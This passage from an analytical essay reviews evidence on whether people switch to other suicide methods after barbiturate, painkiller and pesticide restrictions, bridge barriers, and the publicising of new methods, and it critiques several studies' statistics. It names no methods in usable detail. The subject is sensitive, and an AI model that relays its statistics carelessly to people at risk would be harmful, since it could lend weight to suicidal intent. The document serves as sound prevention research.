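Barbiturate suicides in Sweden were too rare to show much about whether people switch methods. They fell from 1.15 per 100,000 in 1984 to 0.2 in 1990. Sweden's total suicide rate was between 25 and 30 per 100,000, so barbiturates accounted for only about 4% of suicides. If everyone had switched and died by another method, the rate for other methods would have been about 3 or 4% higher than it otherwise would have been. That rate fell by 11%, probably for reasons that had little to do with barbiturates, and a decline that large could hide complete substitution. Lim and colleagues also note some increase in suicides by painkillers and antidepressants,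 which fits people's tendency to switch between similar methods.

A Swedish study by Melander and colleagues, described in the textbook, had a comparison group, which most of this research lacks. Malmö, which had the country's highest suicide rate and its highest rate of prescriptions for tranquillisers and sleeping pills, began to monitor prescriptions and ran an information campaign. Prescriptions fell by 12% and suicides by 25%, while suicide rose over the following seven years in Gothenburg, which had no campaign. But the city with the highest suicide rate in the country is likely to see some fall even without intervention, because an unusually bad period is often followed by a more typical one. A 12% cut in prescriptions also seems unlikely to have prevented a quarter of all suicides by itself.

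Nobody can isolate the effect of Denmark's barbiturate restrictions, because the country made other changes around the same time. Household gas became safer during the 1980s, the government restricted the prescribing of barbiturates and one type of painkiller in 1986, and cars began to have catalytic converters in 1989. The total suicide rate halved between 1985 and 2000, from 27.89 to 13.72 per 100,000. It probably wouldn't have fallen so far if people had simply switched from each restricted method to whatever remained. But the fall in "other methods" after the barbiturate restrictions includes the fall in gas suicides, so the Danish ratio of 0.90 doesn't show whether people who lost access to barbiturates switched to another method.

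### Painkiller packs in Britain

In 1998, Britain limited how many tablets of common painkillers a shop could sell in one pack. This is one of the few restrictions that researchers have studied with an interrupted time series. In England and Wales, the ratio was 0.60 (0.46 to 0.77) for suicides by the main painkiller concerned and 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) for suicides by other methods. Suicides by this painkiller fell 54%, from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009, but Lim and colleagues list the reduction as 43%. The lower figure probably allows for a decline that was already under way.

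The results are weak evidence about total suicides, because the painkiller was involved in only 3% of them. If all 80 people (149 minus 69) had died by another method instead, suicides by other methods would have been less than 2% higher. The estimate for other methods is too imprecise to detect an increase that small.

Non-fatal self-harm is more informative here because it is far more common. Steeg and colleagues describe a review by Morgan and colleagues in which hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by between 11% and 31% in five of six studies. The evidence on deaths was mixed, and the studies followed people for only a year or two. The smaller packs therefore seem to have reduced the number of serious overdoses as well as the danger of each one. The admission figures would miss any of these people who harmed themselves in another way and did not go to hospital.

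Britain later went further and withdrew a prescription painkiller altogether between 2005 and 2007. Suicides by that drug almost disappeared in England and Wales, with a ratio of 0.04. The ratio for other methods was 0.92, even though a recession began in 2008. Doctors had started to prescribe alternatives before the withdrawal was complete, so patients in pain may have had a different medicine at home instead.

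### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka and South Korea

Pesticides matter more for total suicides because in some countries they accounted for most of them. Sri Lanka banned a series of highly hazardous pesticides from 1984 onwards. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports that the rate of suicide by poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. Poisoning's share of all suicides fell from 79% to 48%, so the total rate fell from about 53 to about 23. The rate for all other methods combined therefore rose from about 11 to about 12, offsetting only a few per cent of the fall in poisoning.

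One other method became more common, particularly among people aged 17 to 25. Its rate rose from 3 per 100,000 in 1975–77 to 8 in 2010–12. Even if all the additional people who died this way would otherwise have used pesticides, they would offset only 16% of the fall in poisoning. The bans may not explain all of that fall, because suicide began to decline in the early 1980s among people aged 17 to 25 and in the late 1980s among those aged 26 to 35, well before the 1995 ban that preceded the steepest decline.

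Self-harm did not fall along with deaths. Between 2004 and 2010, hospital admissions for poisoning rose by 41% among men and 56% among women, while deaths per 100 pesticide admissions roughly halved. The admissions include accidents, and may have risen partly because more people were reaching hospital. Still, the two trends together suggest that many lives were saved because people survived an act that would earlier have killed them. Deaths followed a similar pattern after further bans between 2008 and 2011. Pesticide suicides fell by 4.3 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2015, and all suicides fell by 4.0, an offset share of 7%.

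South Korea banned a widely used weedkiller in 2011 and 2012. From 2011 to 2013, pesticide suicides fell by 2.59 per 100,000 people and all suicides fell by 4.64, so at least 2.05 of the total decline did not come directly from the ban. Suicide had risen after the 2008 financial crisis and may have been returning to its earlier level. Suicides by two other forms of poisoning increased, which could mean some people switched methods, but suicides by the most common remaining method fell by more.

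Taiwan is the main case on the other side. Pesticide suicides there fell from 7.7 to 2.5 per 100,000 between 1987 and 2010, after the government had banned dozens of products. Suicides by other methods rose by 7.7 per 100,000, about one and a half times the fall. As with Dutch household gas, substitution cannot explain all of a rise that is larger than the fall, and unemployment was also increasing. But the figures do not rule out that many people switched methods.

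The evidence for pesticide bans across countries is nevertheless strong. Steeg and colleagues rated a review by Rubbo and colleagues as high quality, and it included studies that allowed for earlier trends. In the better studies, pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61% and total suicides by 7% to 45%. Regulations that stopped short of a ban had less effect. Only one of five studies of these regulations was large enough to detect an effect on non-fatal self-poisoning, and it found none.

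### Pooling 29 restrictions

Lim and colleagues used a regression across 29 restrictions, from 62 studies in 26 countries, to test whether people generally switch to other methods when a poison is restricted. They plotted each restriction as a point, with the change in suicide by the restricted poison on one axis and the change in suicide by all other methods on the other, and fitted a straight line. If people switch methods, the line should slope downwards.

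Lim and colleagues wrote that a slope of −1 would mean other methods rose, on average, by as much as the restricted method fell. They found a slope of −0.06 (95% interval −0.25 to 0.14) and concluded that there was no sign of substitution. By their benchmark, the interval would rule out an offset of more than 25% of the fall.

The benchmark is wrong for the fitted line. The caption gives the line as y = −0.058x − 1.621, where x is the change in suicide by *other* methods, so the line predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in the others. The intercept supports this reading. It is the predicted y when x is zero, and −1.621 is a plausible change for the restricted method, whose median change was −1.18 per 100,000, but would be a strange one for the other methods, whose changes centred on −0.09.

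The direction matters because suicide by other methods changes for many reasons. Let R be the change in suicide by the restricted method, O the change in suicide by other methods, E the part of O that has nothing to do with the restriction, and s the offset share. Then

O = −sR + E.

If E is unrelated to R, a line that predicts O from R has a slope of −s, which is −1 when everyone switches. A line that predicts R from O has a different slope:

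−s × (variance of R ÷ variance of O).

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. When O varies much more than R, this slope is close to zero even if everyone switches.

The middle half of the published changes ran from −2.03 to −0.46 for the restricted method, a width of 1.57, and from −2.22 to 1.65 for other methods, a width of 3.87. If both sets of changes are roughly bell-shaped, the ratio of their variances is (1.57 ÷ 3.87)², or about 0.16. As a first estimate, complete substitution would therefore give a slope of about −0.16, which is well inside the reported interval.

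That estimate is probably too close to zero, because a few very large falls seem to stretch the distribution for the restricted method. The reported interval allows a second estimate that does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.095. In a simple regression with 29 points, the ratio of the variances equals 27 times the squared standard error plus the squared slope. This comes to 0.25, so complete substitution would give a slope of about −0.25, at the edge of the interval.

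Dividing the reported slope by the second ratio gives an estimated offset share of about 23%, with a 95% interval from roughly −55% to 100%. The pooled test is therefore compatible with none, half or very nearly all of the people switching methods. It cannot support the claim that increases in other methods were coincidental.

The calculation also assumes that unrelated changes in suicides by other methods did not depend on how much suicides by the restricted method fell. If suicide was falling generally in some countries, R and O would both fall there, which would hide substitution. Denmark adds to this problem because it contributed several restrictions from the same years. The fall in its gas suicides counts as a fall in "other methods" when barbiturates are the restricted method, and the fall in its barbiturate suicides counts the same way when the restricted method is gas.

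The medians are slightly more informative than the slope. Suicide by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000, while suicide by other methods hardly changed. With complete substitution, other methods should typically have risen by about as much as the restricted method fell, if unrelated rises and falls roughly cancelled out across the 29 restrictions, though they may not have. Much better evidence against complete substitution comes from Australia and Sri Lanka, where the restricted method had been common enough that a switch to other methods would have been visible.

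### Twenty reviews of means restriction

Steeg and colleagues examined 20 systematic reviews on topics ranging from medicines and pesticides to firearms and barriers. The reviews drew on 179 studies from 32 countries. Steeg and colleagues rated the quality of each review and measured how often the reviews relied on the same studies. Where the overlap was high, they prioritized recent and higher-quality reviews to avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly.

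They rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low, the bottom grade, given to reviews with two or more critical weaknesses. Most often, these reviews had not registered a protocol in advance or listed why each rejected study was left out. These failings make a review harder to trust, but they do not show that its conclusion is wrong, and few researchers registered protocols before 2011. The ratings can also miss serious problems. Lim and colleagues' review received one of the better grades, moderate to high, because the ratings cover how researchers search for, select and assess studies, and would not detect a regression with the wrong benchmark.

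Steeg and colleagues concluded that several kinds of means restriction work. Pesticide bans reduced pesticide suicides and total suicides. Restrictions on medicines reduced hospital admissions and deaths involving those medicines, though longer follow-up would show whether the benefit lasts. Barriers had large effects at the sites where they were built. Firearm restrictions had smaller effects, and the evidence for them was weaker. Apart from the pesticide studies, almost all the evidence came from rich countries.

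Fourteen of the 20 reviews examined whether people shifted to other methods or places, and the findings varied with the kind of restriction. According to several reviews, the studies they included were poorly suited to detecting such shifts.

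## Barriers on bridges

A barrier on a bridge gives a clearer test of displacement than a national restriction on gas or medicines, because it goes up at one place on a known date. If people go somewhere else instead, many of the displaced deaths should occur at other bridges or tall buildings in the same city, where researchers can count them. Researchers can also use suicides by unrelated methods in that city to estimate roughly how the rate would have changed without the barrier. The main drawback is that few people die at any one bridge, often fewer than ten a year.

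Studies of bridge barriers report three different outcomes, and people often take evidence on one as evidence on another. Deaths at the bridge show whether the barrier works there. The region's deaths by jumping show whether people jumped from somewhere else instead. Only the region's total suicides, by all methods, show whether fewer people died.

### Deaths at nearby sites

*The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) pooled nine studies of barriers, nets and similar measures. Deaths per year at the protected sites fell by 86% (95% interval 79% to 91%). Some of the studies also counted deaths at other jumping sites in the same city, which rose by 44% (15% to 81%). Deaths at the protected sites and the other sites combined fell by 28% (13% to 40%).

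Pirkis and colleagues did not calculate an offset share, but their three percentages imply one. Suppose 100 people a year died at the protected sites before the barriers and x people died at the other sites. Afterwards, 14 people die at the protected sites and 1.44x at the others, and the total is 72% of what it was:

14 + 1.44x = 0.72 × (100 + x)

This gives x = 81, so deaths at the protected sites fall by 86 and deaths elsewhere rise by about 35. The offset share is 41%.

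The raw counts give a lower offset share, 27%. In the cities with data on other sites, deaths fell from 3.4 to 0.5 a year at the protected sites and rose from 2.8 to 3.6 a year elsewhere. Toronto probably explains part of the gap. It had many more deaths than most other cities, but it supplied 9 of the 57 years observed before the barriers and only 4 of the 42 years after. A raw average therefore gives too little weight to Toronto's later years, when deaths at its other bridges had risen. The pooled model adjusts for such differences between studies.

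The 28% fall also covers fewer deaths than it appears to. Pirkis and colleagues describe it as a fall in all jumping suicides in the study cities, but their total before the barriers was 354 deaths, and Toronto alone had about 500. The total must leave out most deaths from Toronto's buildings, so the 28% would not reflect it if people there went to a building instead of another bridge.

Later reviews reached different results for other sites. Steeg and colleagues cite an estimate that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for health services in England, pooled from seven studies. The rate ratio was 1.46, but the increase was not statistically significant because the interval, 0.84 to 2.54, includes 1. NICE's *Rationale and impact* says that people stopped by a barrier "will not automatically go somewhere else and try again".

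That is true, but the estimate does not rule out displacement. The interval runs from a 16% fall in deaths at other sites to a 154% rise. If there are 81 deaths elsewhere for every 100 at the protected sites, as in the calculation above, a 107% rise would cancel the whole benefit of the barriers. The NICE result is therefore compatible with everyone the barriers stopped dying at another site, and also with none of them doing so. Its central estimate is almost the same as the 2013 estimate, which researchers generally read as evidence of some displacement.

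The table shows four pooled results as offset shares, calculated with the same ratio of 81 to 100 and the same 86% fall at the protected sites.

| Review | Rate ratio at other sites | Implied offset share |
|---|---|---|
| Pirkis and colleagues, 2013 | 1.44 (1.15 to 1.81) | 41% (14% to 76%) |
| NICE, 2018 | 1.46 (0.84 to 2.54) | 43% (−15% to 144%) |
| Bandara and colleagues, 2022 | 1.01 (0.85 to 1.20) | 1% (−14% to 19%) |
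| Too and colleagues, 2025 | 0.99 (0.72 to 1.38) | −1% (−26% to 36%) |

The two recent estimates are much better evidence against large-scale displacement to nearby sites. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* (Bandara, Pirkis and colleagues, 2022) pooled ten studies, and its interval is consistent with an offset of at most about a fifth. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) looked separately at places of the same type within about 10 km and found no change. The 2025 study could not adjust for population growth, which tends to increase deaths at other sites and so makes displacement look larger than it is.

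A search of bridges within 10 km could still miss some displaced deaths, because someone who would have travelled a long way to a particular bridge might instead die close to home. Too and colleagues cite an Australian study in which more than 70% of people who died at frequently used locations lived over 5 km away. But these journeys also suggest that the place itself matters to people, because of its reputation or some personal meaning, and that an equivalent structure may not attract them. This slightly weakens the argument that a person who did not get harmful encouragement from a chatbot would have found it elsewhere, because people may not use an alternative even when it is easy to reach.

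### Toronto after four years and after eleven

Toronto completed a barrier on its Bloor Street Viaduct in 2003. *Effect of a barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on suicide rates* (Sinyor and Levitt, 2010) compared the nine years before construction with the first four years after it. Deaths at the viaduct fell from 9.3 a year to none. But deaths at other bridges rose from 8.7 a year to 14.2, and deaths from buildings rose from 38.5 to 42.7, although the rise at buildings could easily have been chance. Citywide, deaths by jumping barely changed, from 56.4 a year to 56.6. Sinyor and Levitt suggested that a barrier may not lower the total when there are comparable bridges nearby.

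Seven years later, Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues (2017) reported different results in *Did the suicide barrier work after all?*, which compared the 11 years before the barrier's completion with the 11 years after, adjusting for population growth.

| Deaths per year in Toronto | 1993–2003 | 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The viaduct | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Other bridges | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Buildings | 38.1 | 41.2 |
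| All jumping | 57.0 | 51.3 |
| Other methods | 190.8 | 160.4 |
| All suicides | 247.8 | 211.7 |

Deaths at other bridges had returned to about their earlier level. If they averaged 14.2 a year until mid-2007, they must have averaged about 8 a year from then until 2014. At bridges within walking distance of the viaduct, where displacement seems most likely, deaths fell from 6.3 to 5.0 a year. The choice of years also made a small difference, because the 2017 study counted the construction period as "before", although deaths at the nearest comparable bridge were already rising by then.

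A short study could miss the slow shift to other methods that Daigle expected. It could also overstate displacement, as the short study in Toronto did with the shift to other bridges. Researchers therefore need a long follow-up to guard against both errors.

Sinyor and colleagues think news coverage helped cause the temporary rise. Major outlets published 207 articles about suicide and the viaduct between 1998 and 2003, and about a quarter of them criticised the barrier, some by saying that people would find another way. Each additional article in a year was associated with about 1.1% more deaths from bridges the next year and about 0.6% fewer deaths from buildings, which are more common. Both changes come to roughly 0.2 deaths a year, so coverage may have influenced where people died rather than how many did. But that effect alone should have reduced deaths from buildings in the years after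 the heavy coverage, and they rose slightly.

Deaths from buildings are the main weakness in the more hopeful reading of the Toronto data. Away from the viaduct, deaths by jumping rose from 48.0 to 51.2 a year, an increase equal to 36% of the fall at the viaduct. The 95% interval for buildings alone extends to a 24% rise, or about 9 more deaths a year, which would cancel the entire fall at the viaduct. Suicide by other methods fell by 16%. If jumping elsewhere had followed the same trend, it would have dropped to about 40 deaths a year, 11 below the actual figure. These numbers are consistent with complete displacement from the viaduct to buildings, but also with a separate rise in deaths from buildings, which is plausible because Toronto built many residential towers in this period.

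Gratzer's *From the Editor* summarises a third Toronto study, an interrupted time series covering 1998 to 2020. Suicides from bridges dropped by 49% when the barrier was finished and did not rebound, which is strong evidence that people did not move permanently to other bridges. The study also found no change in suicides by other methods, with a ratio of 1.04. But about 214 people a year died by those methods, so a ratio of 1.04 means eight or nine more deaths a year, about as many as used to occur at the viaduct. The researchers estimated that the barrier had saved 150 lives, or about nine a year for 17 years. This estimate assumes that almost nobody died in another way instead.

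### All jumping deaths and all suicides

The barrier on the Clifton suspension bridge in Bristol shows how a simple offset share can mislead. In *Effect of barriers on the Clifton suspension bridge, England, on local patterns*, Bennewith, Nowers and Gunnell found that deaths at the bridge fell from 8.2 to 4.0 a year after the barrier went up in 1998. Deaths by jumping at other sites in the area rose from 6.2 to 8.4 a year, which would offset 52% of the fall at the bridge. But very little of that rise can have been displacement from the bridge, because it was entirely among women, in line with a national trend, and men accounted for 90% of the deaths at the bridge.

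Deaths by jumping in the Bristol area fell from 14.4 to 12.4 a year, a change well within the range of chance, and the area's overall suicide rate did not change. Someone could accurately report that the barrier halved deaths at the bridge, had no clear effect on deaths by jumping, or had no effect on the overall suicide rate, depending on which outcome they chose.

Auckland, New Zealand, provides better evidence for displacement. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013) describes how the city took a barrier off a bridge and later put one back. Deaths at the bridge rose after the removal and stopped after the replacement. A general trend in suicide could hardly have reversed at those two moments, so the barrier clearly affected deaths at the bridge. But the total number of deaths by jumping in the city did not change, as one would expect if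 people who would have jumped from the bridge went elsewhere when it had a barrier. There were so few deaths, though, that a moderate change in the total could have gone unnoticed.

Deaths at Melbourne's West Gate Bridge stopped after a barrier went up. Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023) looked for displaced deaths across the whole state of Victoria, Australia, so that their count would include people who travelled out of the city. They found no increase at other bridges or other jumping sites (*Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*).

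Combining such studies, Too and colleagues estimated that means restriction reduced deaths at the protected sites by 91% and deaths by the same method across the study areas by 23% (8% to 35%). Most of the studies concerned jumping, and a few concerned railways. Before the changes, the areas averaged about 21 deaths a year by the method studied, including about 5 at the protected sites. A 23% fall is nearly 5 deaths a year, roughly what we would expect if nobody had gone elsewhere. An 8% fall, the bottom of the interval, would mean that about 60% of the deaths had moved. Deaths at places of a different or unspecified type may have risen by 19% (−10% to 58%), and deaths from buildings would tend to appear in this category after a bridge closes. Too and colleagues conclude that the displacement argument is "likely to be false". Their results support this conclusion for complete displacement,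 but do not rule out a substantial partial shift.

For suicides by all methods, the pooled ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.14. This is almost no evidence about whether barriers save lives, because the expected effect on the total is so small. The viaduct accounted for about 4% of Toronto's suicides, and Too and colleagues report that all frequently used locations in Australia together account for about 1% of the country's suicides. Even a barrier that prevented every death at its site would change the total by less than its ordinary variation. Toronto's total fell by 36 deaths a year, four times as many as the barrier could have prevented at the viaduct, so other causes must explain most of the decline.

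Pirkis and colleagues argue that the overall suicide rate may be the wrong measure for this reason. A single city's total is too noisy to judge a barrier by, as they say, but it is the only one of the three outcomes that would include a person who gave up on the bridge and died at home by another method. A study by Glasgow, which they describe, tried to get around the problem by comparing 3,116 US counties. Counties near landmark bridges had more suicides by jumping, but not more suicides overall. People without such a bridge nearby could have used other methods, or the extra deaths could have been too few to show up in the total.

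### The Golden Gate Bridge

Workers completed a safety net at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco at the start of 2024. The bridge's operator confirmed eight suicides there that year, compared with about 30 a year over the previous two decades. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a 73% fall from numbers that large. In September 2026, Maxwell reported in *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill* that US senators Alex Padilla and Thom Tillis were citing the drop in support of a bill to help state and local governments build similar barriers.

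Deaths fell by a similar amount in Switzerland. *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings* covered every bridge in the country with a high number of suicides, and found a 72% drop across the sites with safety measures, even though some of those measures did little. The survey did not depend on which results researchers had chosen to publish, so it is good evidence that barriers and nets reduce suicides at the sites that have them. Neither figure measures what happened to the people who would otherwise have died there.

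In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom police or others had stopped from jumping from the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The other 6%, roughly 30 people, had died by suicide or in some other violent way. That is similar to the 7% who eventually died by suicide in the review of 90 studies of people treated after an attempt.

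The weakness of Seiden's study is that the people who were stopped may have differed from those who died. Someone who hesitates or is visibly upset is more likely to be stopped, and may also be less certain about dying. Being stopped by a person also differs from meeting a barrier because it may lead to a conversation, a call to the family or treatment. People who jumped and survived are more like those who died, and Pirkis and colleagues note that they also rarely go on to die by suicide. But there are few of them, and surviving may change how a person feels about dying.

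Seiden probably missed some deaths that happened after he finished counting. He could have followed the people stopped in 1971 for at most seven years. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, a 37-year study of people who had poisoned themselves, found that suicides continued for almost four decades.

These problems would have to be very large to reverse Seiden's conclusion. If 6% of the people who were stopped later died by suicide, most of the people who died at the bridge would have died by suicide anyway only if their risk was more than eight times as high. If a longer follow-up had raised the 6% to 10%, their risk would have to be more than five times as high.

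## When information about a new method spreads

Barriers and bans restrict access to methods people already know about, while books, news coverage and websites can make a little-known method familiar, as a chatbot might. If a publicised method only replaces others, deaths by other methods should fall as deaths by that method rise. If it adds deaths, the total should rise.

### A book for people with terminal illnesses

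*Final Exit*, an American bestseller published in March 1991, recommended two methods of suicide to terminally ill people. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City in the year before publication and the year after. Deaths by one of the methods rose substantially, but deaths by the other did not, and the city's total number of suicides did not change significantly.

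Marzuk, Tardiff and Leon (1994) then compared 1990 with 1991 for the whole United States. Deaths by one publicised method rose by 31%, from 334 to 437, and deaths by the other rose by 5%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides did not change. In *Suicide and the news and information media*, Pirkis, Blood and colleagues (2018) use this evidence to suggest that the book may have influenced only the choice of method. They also call the book's influence causal. These claims are consistent because a book can cause someone to die by one method instead of another without causing the death.

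The flat total is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks. The two national increases add up to 274 deaths, less than 1% of the roughly 30,000 suicides a year in the United States at the time. Chance alone can move a total of that size by several hundred from one year to the next, so the national total would have looked much the same whether everyone had switched from another method or nobody had.

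The New York researchers also looked for traces of the book. Of the 144 people who died by the two methods in the year after publication, 15 had a copy nearby or left a note modelled on an example in it. Six of the 15 showed no evidence of serious illness. More than 15 had probably read or heard about the book, since someone who borrowed it or heard about it on television might leave no trace. For a reader who was close to death from an illness, the book may have brought death forward by weeks or months, which is time displacement. The six with no evidence of serious illness probably lost far more time, but we cannot tell from these records whether they would have died by another method.

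Derek Humphry, who wrote the book, objected that families often remove the evidence when a terminally ill person dies this way, so the coroner records the illness as the cause. That would exaggerate the share of readers who were not seriously ill. Some deaths the book influenced would also be missing from both the count for the method and the total.

### Hong Kong and Taiwan

In November 1998, newspapers in Hong Kong heavily covered a suicide by a method that had been almost unknown there. Within five years, it was the second most common suicide method in both Hong Kong and Taiwan. *Regional Changes* (2014), a study of eight places in East and Southeast Asia, found no sign that the materials had rapidly become easier to get. Knowledge of the method had spread, and perhaps also a sense that it was acceptable.

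The first results suggested that people used the new method in place of others. Psychiatrists at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (2002) found that the publicised method accounted for none of the city's suicides in 1997 and 10.1% in 1999, while the overall rate stayed the same. If all of those deaths had been additional, they would have raised the total by about 11%. Hong Kong had roughly 800 suicides a year, so chance variation could just about have hidden a rise of that size.

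Longer studies found something different. Liu, Beautrais and colleagues (2007) found that overall suicide rates rose by more than 20% in both Hong Kong and urban Taiwan from 1997 to 2002, with no matching fall in suicides by older methods. *Suicide epidemics* gives Hong Kong's rate as 12 per 100,000 before the first publicised case and 18.6 in 2003, when the method accounted for a quarter of suicides. That implies about 4.7 deaths per 100,000 by the publicised method and 13.9 by others, so suicide by other methods had risen too. Hong Kong had also been through the Asian financial crisis, which could have raised suicide by every method and hidden some switching.

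*The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* reports that deaths by the publicised method rose from 32 in 1998 to 1,346 in 2005. Between 1999 and 2006, Taiwan's total suicide rate rose from 14.8 to 24.2 per 100,000, with the new method accounting for 7.3 of the increase and other methods for 2.1. But the total had been climbing since 1992 and did not climb faster when the new method appeared, so the increase is not clear evidence of added deaths. Suicides by other methods might have kept rising if people had not switched to the new one.

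If all of these deaths were displaced, Taiwan's suicide rate would have risen by about 7% a year from 1999 to 2006 even without the new method. That could have happened, because suicide by other methods had been rising by more than 10% a year in the mid-1990s. But that rise slowed to under 2% a year from about 1997, two years before the new method took off, and *Suicide epidemics* treats this two-year gap as a reason to doubt substitution. For men, however, the 95% interval for the date of the slowdown runs from 1995 to 2005, so the slowdown could have started when people began switching to the new method.

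A comparison within Taiwan avoids much of this problem. Chang, Gunnell and colleagues (2010) sorted the country's 358 townships into seven levels, from most urban to most rural. The publicised method spread faster in the cities. The table shows suicides per 100,000 in the most urban and most rural levels, from 1999–2001 to 2005–07. The rate for other methods is the total rate minus the rate for the publicised method.

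| Group | Publicised method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Men, most urban | 1.3 to 11.4 | 20.0 to 20.1 |
| Men, most rural | 0.7 to 7.3 | 30.7 to 30.5 |
| Women, most urban | 0.2 to 4.2 | 10.9 to 10.9 |
| Women, most rural | 0.2 to 3.0 | 14.1 to 14.3 |

Among men, deaths by the publicised method rose by 10.1 per 100,000 in the most urban townships and by 6.6 in the most rural. If people were switching methods, the rate of suicide by other methods should have fallen more in the cities, where more people would have switched. That rate hardly changed in either place. The most rural townships had so few deaths that chance could shift their rate for other methods by two or three per 100,000, nearly as much as the expected difference. But Chang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared all urban townships with all rural ones. The gap between town and country in suicide by other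 methods persisted, while the gap in total suicides among men shrank from 6.7 per 100,000 to 0.9.

The pattern by age is similar. From 1999 to 2006, the total suicide rate rose by 10% a year among Taiwanese men aged 15 to 44, 6% among those aged 45 to 64 and 2% among those 65 and over. Suicide by other methods rose by 1% to 2% a year in all three groups. Among women in the same age groups, the total rose by 7%, 3% and 1% a year. *Suicide mortality trends by sex, age and method in Taiwan, 1971–2005* reports that the new method had become epidemic among people aged 25 to 44. So totals grew fastest at the ages where the new method was most common, and there was no sign that suicide by other methods slowed to compensate.

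Chang and colleagues concluded that many of the people who died by the publicised method "would not otherwise have died by suicide". The best evidence for this is that suicide by other methods did not fall in the groups that took up the new one. Part of their case was also that these people differed in age, sex and where they lived from those who used other methods. That argument is weak by itself, because young city dwellers who switched methods would produce the same differences.

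*Suicide epidemics* roughly estimates that 30% of the people who used the method in Taiwan, about 205 a year, would not have died if it had never become popular. This is probably too low, because the 30% is the approximate fall in total British suicides after household gas became safer, and that total included many suicides that did not involve gas. If 13% would have died by another method instead, as estimated for Britain between 1963 and 1975, the figure would be nearer 590 a year.

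The method's later decline in Hong Kong also counts against displacement. Its share of suicides fell from 24.2% in 2002–04 to 17.1% in 2007–09, according to *The diffusion of a new method of suicide*. *Regional Changes* reports that suicides by other methods also fell, whereas they should have risen if the new method had mainly been replacing them. But a general fall in suicide could have hidden a return to older methods.

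### Places where the total did not rise

The same publicised method had different effects elsewhere. *Regional Changes* reports that total suicides rose along with suicides by this method among Japanese women. Among Japanese men, suicides by other methods fell as the new one spread, which suggests some substitution. Total suicides did not rise with the method in South Korea or Singapore, where fewer people used it. Men (2025) describes parts of Australia and Sweden where deaths by a different publicised method increased while total suicides stayed level or fell.

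*Regional Changes* also counts nearly 50,000 "excess" deaths by the publicised method across five places by 2011. This figure compares deaths by the method with an earlier baseline for the same method, so it doesn't estimate additional deaths overall. It would be just as high if every person had switched from another method. Japan accounts for almost two thirds of the total, and its official category also included deaths by a different method that spread from 2008.

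### Germany and online information

In *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?* (2017), Paul, Mergl and Hegerl looked for a similar effect in Germany. They expected that deaths by a publicised method had kept rising since 2007, especially among women and people under 25, and that the rise would follow Google searches for related terms. They used federal records of all suicides from 1998 to 2015 and search data from 2007 to 2015.

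Deaths by the publicised method rose from 184 in 2007 to 537 in 2015. They rose by 500% among women, from 15 to 90, and by 164% among men, from 169 to 447, but men accounted for 278 of the total increase of 353. More than half of the increase was among people aged 45 to 64, while people under 25 accounted for 32 of it.

Germany's total suicide rate fell from 14.19 per 100,000 in 1998 to 11.86 in 2006, and then the decline stopped. From 2007 to 2015, the rate for men showed no clear trend, while the rate for women rose by 1.7% a year (95% interval 0.9% to 2.5%). The paper's abstract gives 2.37% for women, apparently by mistake, since the results section reports that figure for both sexes between 2007 and 2011.

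The publicised method can explain only a small part of the rise among women. An increase of 1.7% a year comes to about 14% over eight years. Germany had nearly 10,000 suicides a year, and even if only a fifth were women, a 14% rise would mean about 280 more deaths in 2015 than in 2007. Deaths by the publicised method rose by 75. Three other categories of method also became more common, and no category fell significantly over the whole period. This gives no sign of switching between methods, but Paul and colleagues note that unemployment and lost income after the 2008 financial crisis may have raised suicide generally, which could have hidden any switching.

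The link to the internet is weaker still. Deaths by the method correlated with searches for "depression" and for a general term connected with the method, at between 0.68 and 0.99 across age and sex groups. But each correlation rests on nine annual figures and could reflect only a shared upward trend. Searches for the phrase that named the method as a form of suicide should have been the strongest evidence of a link, but they were not significantly correlated with deaths in any group. Searches for suicide methods in general tended to fall as deaths rose.

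Other studies of searches have mixed results. Tran and colleagues, as described by Pirkis, Blood and colleagues, found that the volume of suicide-related searches did not predict national suicide rates in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and the United States. In Britain, Bruckner and colleagues found that monthly searches about depression and suicide rose with deaths, but searches about methods did not.

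### Who took up the methods, and how long researchers watched

If the people who use a new method differ from those who usually die by suicide, it is harder to argue that they would have died anyway. The Hong Kong psychiatrists found that few people who used the publicised method had a history of mental illness, which suggests added deaths. But they also found that these people resembled those who had died by an older method, as one would expect if some had switched. In Germany the typical person was a middle-aged man, and men there were already at higher risk than women. Readers of *Final Exit* ranged from people with serious illnesses to people in a short-lived crisis. Pirkis, Blood and colleagues describe a woman who had felt very low for only a few days when she went to some trouble to get the book. She survived an attempt, her mood soon improved, and she was hopeful when doctors saw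 her again.

The length of follow-up may explain part of the difference in results. The studies of the book covered about a year on each side of publication, so the American researchers would have missed a later rise in deaths among its readers. Hong Kong's total also looked unchanged about a year after the first publicised death, but was more than 50% higher by 2003. The German study covered nine years, which was long enough to detect such a rise but also long enough for a financial crisis to affect the total. None of the three cases had a group that the information could not reach. The comparison between town and country in Taiwan comes closest, but city residents had more shops selling the materials as well as more newspapers, cable television and internet access.

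### Whether people would have found the information elsewhere

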